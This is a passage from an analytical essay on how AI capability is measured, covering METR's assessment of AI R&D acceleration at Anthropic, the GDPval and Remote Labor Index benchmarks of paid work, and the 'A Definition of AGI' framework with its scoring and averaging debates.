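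Anthropic gave METR much better evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evidence included data on training, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

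Data on unreleased models made it hard to believe that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

In METR's closest study of the danger that its time horizon was meant to track, the main published measure of the acceleration is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score that isn't expressed in hours of human work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Outsiders can reanalyse the time-horizon data and find its faults, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but they can't check the redacted evidence.

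METR's estimate also left room for disagreement about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic said it might imminently meet it. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. An interval that starts at 1.3 can't establish an observed doubling, so this conclusion depended heavily on the word "expect" in the policy. As with OpenAI's decision on Astra, a threshold for taking precautions shouldn't require proof.

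METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, distinguishes the acceleration of R&D from the danger it poses. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra also estimated how much research labour it would take to double progress. Capabilities depend on the computing power (compute) used for training as well as on methods, so methods might need to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute fixed, doubling that rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.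 Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra suggested ten times as much labour, a very uncertain figure. It roughly matches the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally, but METR's criticism of staff surveys applies to their figure too.

METR is now trying to measure the gain in labour with an experiment. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* describes a pilot, published on November 30, 2026, in which METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make the same model-training program run faster. Each person had eight hours of active working time. Like the biology trial, the pilot measures what people achieve with a model, but both groups had AI, so it can only measure the advantage of a newer model over an older one.

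## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, where capability means paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention danger or mental abilities. Doing most paid work better than people do would be enough for a system to qualify, even if its mental abilities were strange and uneven. It is also required, so a brilliant system that nobody could put to work would not qualify.

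The definition has also mattered for business. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, traces it to April 2018 and notes that OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. An agreement that depends on AGI needs a test for when AGI has arrived, which the charter doesn't provide. It leaves open which humans the system must outperform, how much work counts as "most", and how to measure the value of work. OpenAI may now care less about these questions. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 give AGI less weight, though the charter was still on the company's website in August.

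Two benchmarks from late 2025 measure the value of work. GDPval uses the wages people earn in an occupation, and the Remote Labor Index uses the prices of freelance projects.

### How GDPval gets from wages to tasks

OpenAI built GDPval to estimate AI's economic effects before most companies have adopted the technology. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, drew the tasks from occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and calculated its wage bill by multiplying the number of workers by their average pay. They then took the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest wage bills from each sector. Retail supplied only four, so the list has 44 occupations, whose workers together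 earn about $3 trillion a year.

The researchers had GPT-4o label each task listed for an occupation in the US government's O\*NET database as digital or not. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting each task by survey ratings of its relevance, importance and frequency. For example, a job with three tasks weighted 50%, 30% and 20% passes if the first and last are digital (70%), but fails if only the first is (50%). Because the weights are based on ratings rather than hours worked, paperwork can count for a lot. Registered nurses passed, even though their job involves so much hands-on care.

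For each occupation, people with at least four years' experience in it, and 14 on average, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. For example, in one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a spreadsheet with a quote for a prospective client. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. There are 30 for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

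GDPval's economic purpose explains its choice of occupations, but practical limits excluded much of the work in them. OpenAI left out tasks that require proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people. The 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks O\*NET lists for those occupations, about 14%.

### A blind comparison with a professional

To grade the public tasks, OpenAI hired more people from the same occupations. They saw the request, the reference files, and unlabelled deliverables from a model and a professional, then ranked the deliverables. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

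OpenAI wanted to know whether someone in the business would prefer the model's work, which an answer key couldn't have shown, though it would have been far cheaper. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's work sometimes included its name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. The gap was partly due to presentation. Claude did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate but lost mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers added a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Formatting belongs in an economic test because clients care about it, but a psychologist studying GPT-5's reasoning would want to exclude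 it.

The best official score then rose to 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a February report for Epoch AI. This appears to be the latest score based on human grading. OpenAI left GDPval out of the professional benchmarks when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and didn't say why.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, was still running GDPval tasks on new models that month. Its version, as Brand and Burnham describe it, uses an AI judge to compare models with each other and leaves out the professionals' work. That makes it cheap enough to run on every new model, but it no longer shows whether anyone would choose the model over a person, which is the question behind the economic definition.

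### When a model is worth trying

A model doesn't have to match professionals half the time to be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who has the model attempt a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, H is the time the expert needs without AI, and w is the model's win rate. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so with w at 0.39 the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert would work 1.12 times as fast as before, even though GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a person.

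If M is small enough to ignore, trying the model saves time whenever w is greater than R/H, which is about 27%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. A model that always produced good work would make her only 3.7 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes checking it. A better model might need less checking, but the formula also leaves out the harm from serious failures, which could matter more. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, and one of these could far outweigh the time saved on many other tasks.

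### The Remote Labor Index and the reasonable client

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from finished projects instead of national statistics. They work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After adding projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240.

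Each project in the Remote Labor Index contains the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The work includes animated advertisements, architectural drawings, product designs, music and data analysis. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the AI's output satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did and a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each output by majority vote. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still be unprofessional.

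The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence that they could recognise acceptable work, because almost every output failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

The best system in the first round was Manus, an AI agent product, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on cheap projects. Many failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

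The latest published result is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the jump to July 2026 and gives the score as 16.1%. The center's figure means Fable 5 completed 38 of 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%. Chance can't explain the increase from 2.5%, but better elicitation might explain some of it, since each model in 2026 got up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts.

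The center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. After calibrating the judge on older models, the center found that it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored the model at 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive image-generated picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's AI judges are often bad at using 3D software. The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it would have been good enough for someone who only wanted a ranking. The center kept paying human evaluators because it wanted to know how much work AI can replace.

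An AI system may not be worth using even when a client would accept its work. The center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent that much every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, including the rejected attempts, which is more than the average freelancer charged. Most projects finished under the limit, so the attempts actually cost less, but the full cost would also include checking which projects were acceptable.

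Mazeika and colleagues account for prices with a measure they call "autoflation". It is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if clients use AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply than a person. Suppose ten projects cost $200 each, and an AI system completes one for $20. The total falls from $2,000 to $1,820, so autoflation is 9%. But the formula ignores money spent on the AI's nine failed attempts.

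### Why the same model scored 39% and 1.7%

The two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other. Readers could conclude from GDPval that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, but from the Remote Labor Index that it could do almost none of their work. Both benchmarks tested GPT-5, so differences between models can't explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly finished freelance projects |
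| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Success | Graders rank the output at least as high as a professional's | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the professional's |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best score in the first round | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

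Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to longer projects and to models' general weakness at multimedia work. Models did win less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where the newest models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. This is why it can't calculate a time horizon like METR's from these projects. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

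The kind of output probably matters more. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which models already did well. The Remote Labor Index is heavy on design, video and 3D work, partly because its evaluators look at everything in a web-based viewer. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, for example, because it is hard to assess that way. This removed some of the work that models do best, whereas choosing tasks that are easy to grade usually makes a benchmark easier for AI.

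The two benchmarks also define success differently, and accepting a piece of work is in one respect a lower bar than preferring it to a professional's. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing deliverables, the experts rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and 29% of those losses were unusable, then about 18% of its deliverables were unusable. A client willing to take anything usable might have accepted around 80% of them. A simple acceptance rule would therefore have raised GPT-5's GDPval score and widened the gap between the two benchmarks.

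The Remote Labor Index, however, tests whether a client would accept the whole project, which makes it much more demanding. A client who orders a floor plan, several furniture layouts and a set of realistic images will reject the job if any of them is missing or badly wrong. Suppose a project has ten parts and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will complete less than 3% of such projects.

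Weak elicitation also held the first scores down. According to Brand and Burnham, models originally had one hour in total for projects that took people more than a day, and their computers came with little of the relevant software. The evaluators later improved both, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so weak elicitation wasn't the main reason for the low scores.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were both designed to measure AI's ability to do paid work. Mazeika and colleagues see GDPval as evidence about augmentation, where AI helps a professional with parts of a job, and their own test as evidence about automation, where AI does the whole job. That is a fair description of what the tests measure, but OpenAI also wanted to know how AI might affect the labour market, and its charter's definition requires systems that are "highly autonomous". I therefore treat the distinction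 as a difference in design, because if every such difference counted as a difference in purpose, purpose would always appear to explain the result.

Neither benchmark could show that the charter's definition had been met. GDPval leaves out physical work, and the Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham add that both give the model self-contained tasks and never let it discuss the work with a client. They expect high scores to mean that people delegate and check more work, not that whole professions disappear.

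### Working out what the job is

GDPval requests are detailed, and graders judged 89% of the public ones well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse. A stricter definition of economic capability would also require a system to work out what the person asking for help needs.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 healthcare and finance tasks built on this idea. The healthcare requests average 49 words and the finance requests 81, compared with 337 for GDPval's public tasks. The model has to search through an average of about 20 files in healthcare and 26 in finance, many of them irrelevant. In one task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a fund's first reports from going out to a client today. The files show that someone entered a share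 price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

An attempt passes only if it meets every item on an expert's checklist, which typically has around 50. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. If Finley and colleagues had required only 90% of the items, the pass rates for the same work would have been 62.4% and 58.3%. The strict rule makes some sense, because a report that gets 49 things right is still bad if it tells a colleague to send out a $26 million mistake. But the rule also fails an attempt for a trivial omission. It also compares the model with a written standard rather than with a professional's work, and a busy professional might miss an item too.

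The reference group is also changing, because professionals now use AI themselves. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, with that of experts using AI on GDPval's public tasks. GLM 5.2 matched or beat these experts about half as often as it did against experts working alone, and the experts with AI took about 23% less time. An AI judge made the comparisons and agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32, so the exact numbers are doubtful.

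For an employer, AI-assisted experts are the right comparison because they are the people a system would replace. A model can therefore become less capable in the economic sense without changing, if its human competitors get better tools. OpenAI avoids this in threat assessment by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. A dangerous capability remains dangerous when everyone has access to it, even though it no longer gives anyone a competitive advantage.

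### What wages leave out

GDPval's list of occupations contains little of the work most closely related to the dangers in OpenAI's safety policies.

| Danger | Closest occupations on the list | Examples of occupations not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Software developers; computer and information systems managers | Penetration testers; information security engineers |
| Biological weapons | Registered nurses; nurse practitioners; pharmacists | Microbiologists; laboratory technicians |
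| Political persuasion | Journalists; editors; sales representatives | Campaign staff; public relations managers; fundraising managers |

This is partly because GDPval ranks occupations by total wages within each sector. In professional, scientific and technical services, the last of the five places went to project management specialists, who together earn $109 billion a year. In real estate, it went to concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion. A scientific occupation could therefore earn 50 times as much in total as concierges and still miss the list.

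Adding more occupations would help only up to a point, because a benchmark that draws its tasks from legal employment can't sample the most harmful acts. US wage statistics have no entry for people who spread diseases on purpose or shut down hospitals for ransom. Some are paid by criminal gangs or foreign governments, but their pay doesn't appear in the data, and they wouldn't contribute samples of their work.

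Wages also measure what work is worth to an employer, not the harm it could do to everyone else. The pharmacists on the list together earn about $45 billion a year. A single catastrophe that met OpenAI's threshold for severe harm would do several times that much damage in dollars, but it would have no weight in GDPval. The mismatch is worse for rare tasks, because they add little to total wages even though a threat assessor may care most about something that one person does once.

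### Can a test of paid work reveal dangerous skills?

A defender of economic benchmarks could reply that the benchmarks don't need separate tasks for harmful acts, because these acts require the same skills as lawful work. A programmer fixing a security flaw, for example, needs much the same knowledge as an attacker exploiting it. If so, a model's programming score should be an adequate warning of its ability to attack.

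Software developers are among the occupations GDPval covers, so they make a good test of the argument. GPT-6 Astra has no official GDPval score, but OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on other programming tests. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Astra scored 74.1% and Sol 72.7%, though Artificial Analysis found that Astra did slightly worse than Sol. On OpenAI's test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. Someone who followed only DeepSWE would have missed this sevenfold increase in the exploitation score.

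The difference was clearer on other programming tests. On Terminal-Bench, in which models work through a text-based command line, Astra scored 57.9% and Sol 37.3%. Ordinary programming and breaking into software do share some skills, so a large enough collection of ordinary tasks might have shown that something had changed, but not what. OpenAI could establish that Astra was able to break into a well-defended browser only by testing it on that task.

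Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, are a harder case for the critics of economic benchmarks. Their work is legal, digital and paid, and it is about as close to a cyberattack as legal work can be. GDPval omits them because of how they are classified. The wage statistics include them in "Computer Occupations, All Other", and Patwardhan and colleagues dropped all such catch-all categories before ranking the rest, so penetration testers would have been left out however much they earned.

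OpenAI could easily correct that, but the new tasks would still be a poor test of danger. GDPval's graders would compare the model's report with a professional's, and might prefer the professional's because it was better organised, even if the model had found a more serious flaw. An economic test also measures the product customers can buy. The released version of Astra refuses to create working demonstrations of security flaws, so it would fail some penetration-testing jobs that the underlying model can do. Although a low score would be correct for an employer who wants to use Astra, it would badly mislead a government that fears someone will steal the model or get around its safeguards.

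The argument from overlapping skills is even weaker for persuasion. GDPval includes several sales occupations, but other professionals grade the deliverables, and nobody measures whether a customer buys anything. A test of persuasion has to observe the person being persuaded, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their debaters and canvassers.

### Different weights, different jobs

Zeinali and colleagues kept GDPval's 44 occupations but weighted them by each sector's share of GDP and each occupation's share of the jobs in its sector. They left wages out of the weights because wages are already part of each task's dollar value, and counting them twice would have given well-paid occupations extra influence. The new weights change how much each of the 44 occupations counts, but occupations left out of the original selection still have no weight, and including them would require a different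 selection rule.

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) kept the economic weighting but applied it to physical work, which GDPval's digital filter mostly removes. They broke each occupation's physical tasks into basic actions, such as tightening a bolt or pouring a liquid, and weighted the actions by the economic value of the tasks. They built 25 simulations in which a model controls a robot. The best models failed every test task, while the best published GDPval score at the time was 74%. An estimate of how much economically valuable work AI can do could therefore be very high or close to zero, depending on whether it covers digital or physical work.

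Some of these simulations involve laboratory work, including a titration where the model must add one liquid to another until the colour changes. Such manual skill was one of the obstacles for novices in Active Site's biology trial. Its economic value could justify including it in a benchmark, because companies pay laboratory staff. Aggarwal and Welleck also used other criteria. They selected simulations in several rounds, with separate rounds for strategically important fields and niche occupations, which a ranking by economic value might have missed.

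Cost is the main obstacle to extending GDPval to many more occupations, because professionals must write, review and grade every task. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes a cheaper approach using synthetic tests for each occupation. Scores on these tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations, and usually predicted them at least as well as existing capability benchmarks did. This is enough to give a rough idea of how models would do in a job that GDPval leaves out, such as penetration testing. The approach can't do this for a harmful act that is nobody's job, because there is no professional work to check the synthetic test against.

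## "A Definition of AGI" and capability defined by a theory of human intelligence

In late 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety led two efforts to measure how close AI had come to human ability. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and scored 57% in the other effort, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know which human mental abilities a system has, so they gave it puzzles and memory tests instead of paid projects. Because one organisation led both efforts at about the same time, the contrast is good evidence that purpose affects what testers measure.

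### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose people who are good at continuing number sequences are usually good at logic puzzles too, but only slightly better than others at recognising tunes. Then number sequences and logic puzzles probably depend on a shared ability, and recognising tunes mostly on something else.

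After more than a century of such studies, the theory has three levels. The bottom level contains over 80 narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face or finding a path through a maze. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning, short-term memory and the processing of sounds. The top level is a single general ability, which represents the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Reynolds (2025) explains in *From Checklists to Clusters* that, among the broad abilities, reasoning is typically tied strongly to general ability and speed more weakly.

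Factor analysis can detect only differences between people. If every healthy adult had some ability to exactly the same degree, the method would miss it, even if no mind could work without it. CHC theory is a good guide to how people differ, but it may therefore not list everything a machine would need.

### Ten domains worth ten points each

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains for machines with the 16 broad abilities in one standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and body movement. They also split long-term memory into storing information and retrieving it. Each of the resulting ten domains counts for 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

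| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about packs of pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that a can of crisps has gone mouldy | 0 | 7 |
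| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
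| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The tasks describe what to test and give examples, rather than setting fixed questions. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and other people can decide whether they trust the grader's judgement. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two graders could give the same model different scores.

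The well-educated adult is partly an ideal. One calculus example is to find the value of k for which the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equals 1. The answer is 4, but many people with degrees in history or law couldn't work it out. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, not just someone who went to college.

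Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. This domain covers linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of a story or event, and recalling something word for word. A person who reads a friend's draft novel on Monday can usually say on Tuesday how it ended. GPT-5's weights didn't change as people used it, so it couldn't learn from Monday's conversation in this way.

Developers can work around the problem by giving a model a very long context window (the text it can take into account at once) or letting it search saved documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. They consider these workarounds expensive and poorly suited to work that requires weeks of accumulated context. An employer has less reason to object to a workaround if the work gets done, and a government worried about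 attacks has less reason to disregard one, since an attacker could also rely on saved notes.

People who start from psychology can also disagree about whether GPT-5's memory deserves a zero. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a rival framework of mental abilities, takes no position on how a system implements its memory and measures only how well it keeps track of information over time. A model with a reliable notebook could presumably score well on that test.

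The scores also depend on elicitation. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the system decides how long to think. They gave it no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. Their example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the rule changes. But in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models a version of the card test and two other psychological tests. The models did best on the card test, where several matched the human range. The test versions and model settings probably differed between the two studies, so GPT-5's zero may not hold under other conditions.

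The scores are also old. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and nobody appears to have published a full score for a model released in 2026. This may be partly because the testing is done by hand. The 57% therefore doesn't show how close AI is to human ability at the end of 2026.

### What the theory adds and leaves out

*A Definition of AGI* includes tasks involving rhythms, reaction times and drawing circles with a mouse because psychologists found that people differ in the abilities behind them. A test based on paid work or severe harm would be unlikely to include these tasks. Many are easy for people, which makes them useful for finding gaps in a model's abilities. A model that can write a legal brief but can't find its way through a maze probably doesn't have a mind like a lawyer's, and a benchmark made up of legal briefs wouldn't reveal this.

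"A Definition of AGI" also has large omissions. It gives planning one point out of 100, and its example is planning a two-week trip to three cities. No domain measures whether a system can pursue a goal on its own for days, an ability METR's time horizon was designed to track. The definition excludes physical skill because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than the quality of a robot's hands.

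"A Definition of AGI" also leaves out specialist skill by design. The standard list of 16 broad abilities includes domain-specific knowledge, which would cover a virologist's or a hacker's expertise. But the paper's general knowledge domain covers only what most well-educated people have learned or at least encountered. GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into a well-defended browser would earn it no points. This omission follows from using well-educated adults as the reference group, since most of them can't break into browsers.

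Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that other purposes need other definitions, and they give some. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. They point out that some of these could arrive before AGI. A company could therefore build a system dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards while its AGI score is still well below 100%.

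"A Definition of AGI" also rejects money as a measure of general intelligence, because the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. This example is a weak objection to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which depends on whether a system can do most economically valuable work, not on how much it earns.

### How to add up the domains

CHC theory supplied most of the domains but not their equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with using categories that an AI company can't revise to suit itself, but notes that its weights, memory conditions and method of adding up the scores are still discretionary.

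Acquired knowledge makes a large difference to the total. GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of general ability should leave out stored knowledge and focus on the ability to acquire new skills. If Hendrycks and colleagues had removed those three domains and weighted the other seven equally, GPT-5 would have scored 40% and GPT-4 13%.

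Reynolds objects to equal weights for a different reason. Under them, a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage gets nine points, the same as a system with those scores reversed, even though the second system can still learn. He would weight each ability mainly by how closely it is tied to general ability in people, and partly by whether other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 12% for working memory and 6% for speed. Memory storage gets only 7%, although his example was mainly meant to show its importance. His weights would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, because the domains where it is strong would count for more.

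Reynolds also wants to test systems more than once. If a tester teaches a model some facts, closes the session and comes back a day later, the model should still be able to recall them without outside help. This would test lasting memory better than any single session, though it would take longer and cost more.

The sharpest dispute is about whether strength in one domain should make up for weakness in another at all. If a system scores 60% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, its arithmetic mean is 54%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, is 0%.

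Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean exaggerates progress. Human abilities depend on each other, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. He uses a family of averages,

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where the s's are the domain scores and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's own measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure.)

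Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. It should be 0, because GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, but he replaced that score with one in a million to keep the mean from falling to zero. Using one in a billion instead would have given about 8%, so the 16% depends more on his choice of replacement than on GPT-5's abilities.

The geometric mean is too sensitive near zero to be a good measure of progress. If the system with nine scores of 60% improved from 0% to 1% in its worst domain, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 40%. Going from 1% to 10% would add only another ten points. A grader who marked one memory question leniently could therefore greatly raise a model's score. Fourati's combined measure is less extreme, but it would still give a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth less than 40%.

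He argues that 24% is also more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on it. This is weak support because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to match, and the makers of ARC-AGI-2 could have raised GPT-5's score by including easier puzzles.

The choice of average doesn't affect the definition of AGI itself, because a system that scores 100% in every domain gets 100% from all of these averages. It only affects how we describe a system that falls short. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ability profile (the ten separate scores) along with the total. For most uses the profile is better. An employer who needs recordings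 transcribed should look at the score for hearing and ignore the one for mazes.

### What a correct answer is worth

Each domain score raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a tester has to turn right and wrong answers into a number. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every way of doing this assumes some theory of capability, and that most AI researchers never state theirs.

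Nearly all of them in effect use classical test theory, because they report the average number of correct answers. In this theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The errors average out to zero, so with enough questions the average approaches the true score. The theory treats every question as equally informative.

Item response theory, which testing companies use for many modern exams, infers a hidden ability from the pattern of answers. In its simplest useful form,

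P = σ(aθ − b)

where P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, and b reflects the question's difficulty. The function σ is the logistic function that METR uses for its time horizon. The number a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If b is 0 and a is 2, a test-taker with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of answering correctly and one with an ability of −1 has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer reveals much less.

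Suppose a test has four questions, all with b = 0 and with discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If Model A gets only the first two right and Model B gets only the last two right, both score 50% under classical test theory.

Under item response theory, the best estimate of a model's ability is the value at which its expected score equals its actual score, with each question weighted by its discrimination. The expected score at ability θ is 4σ(2θ) + σ(θ/2). Model A's actual score is 2 + 2 = 4, which gives an ability of about +0.86. Model B's is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives about −0.86. Model A's estimate is much higher because it correctly answered the questions that better separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

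Four questions are far too few to be confident about this. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.9, so the two models could easily be equally able. The discriminations are also usually estimated from earlier test-takers' answers. If those test-takers were people, a question that separates strong people from weak ones might not separate strong models from weak ones.

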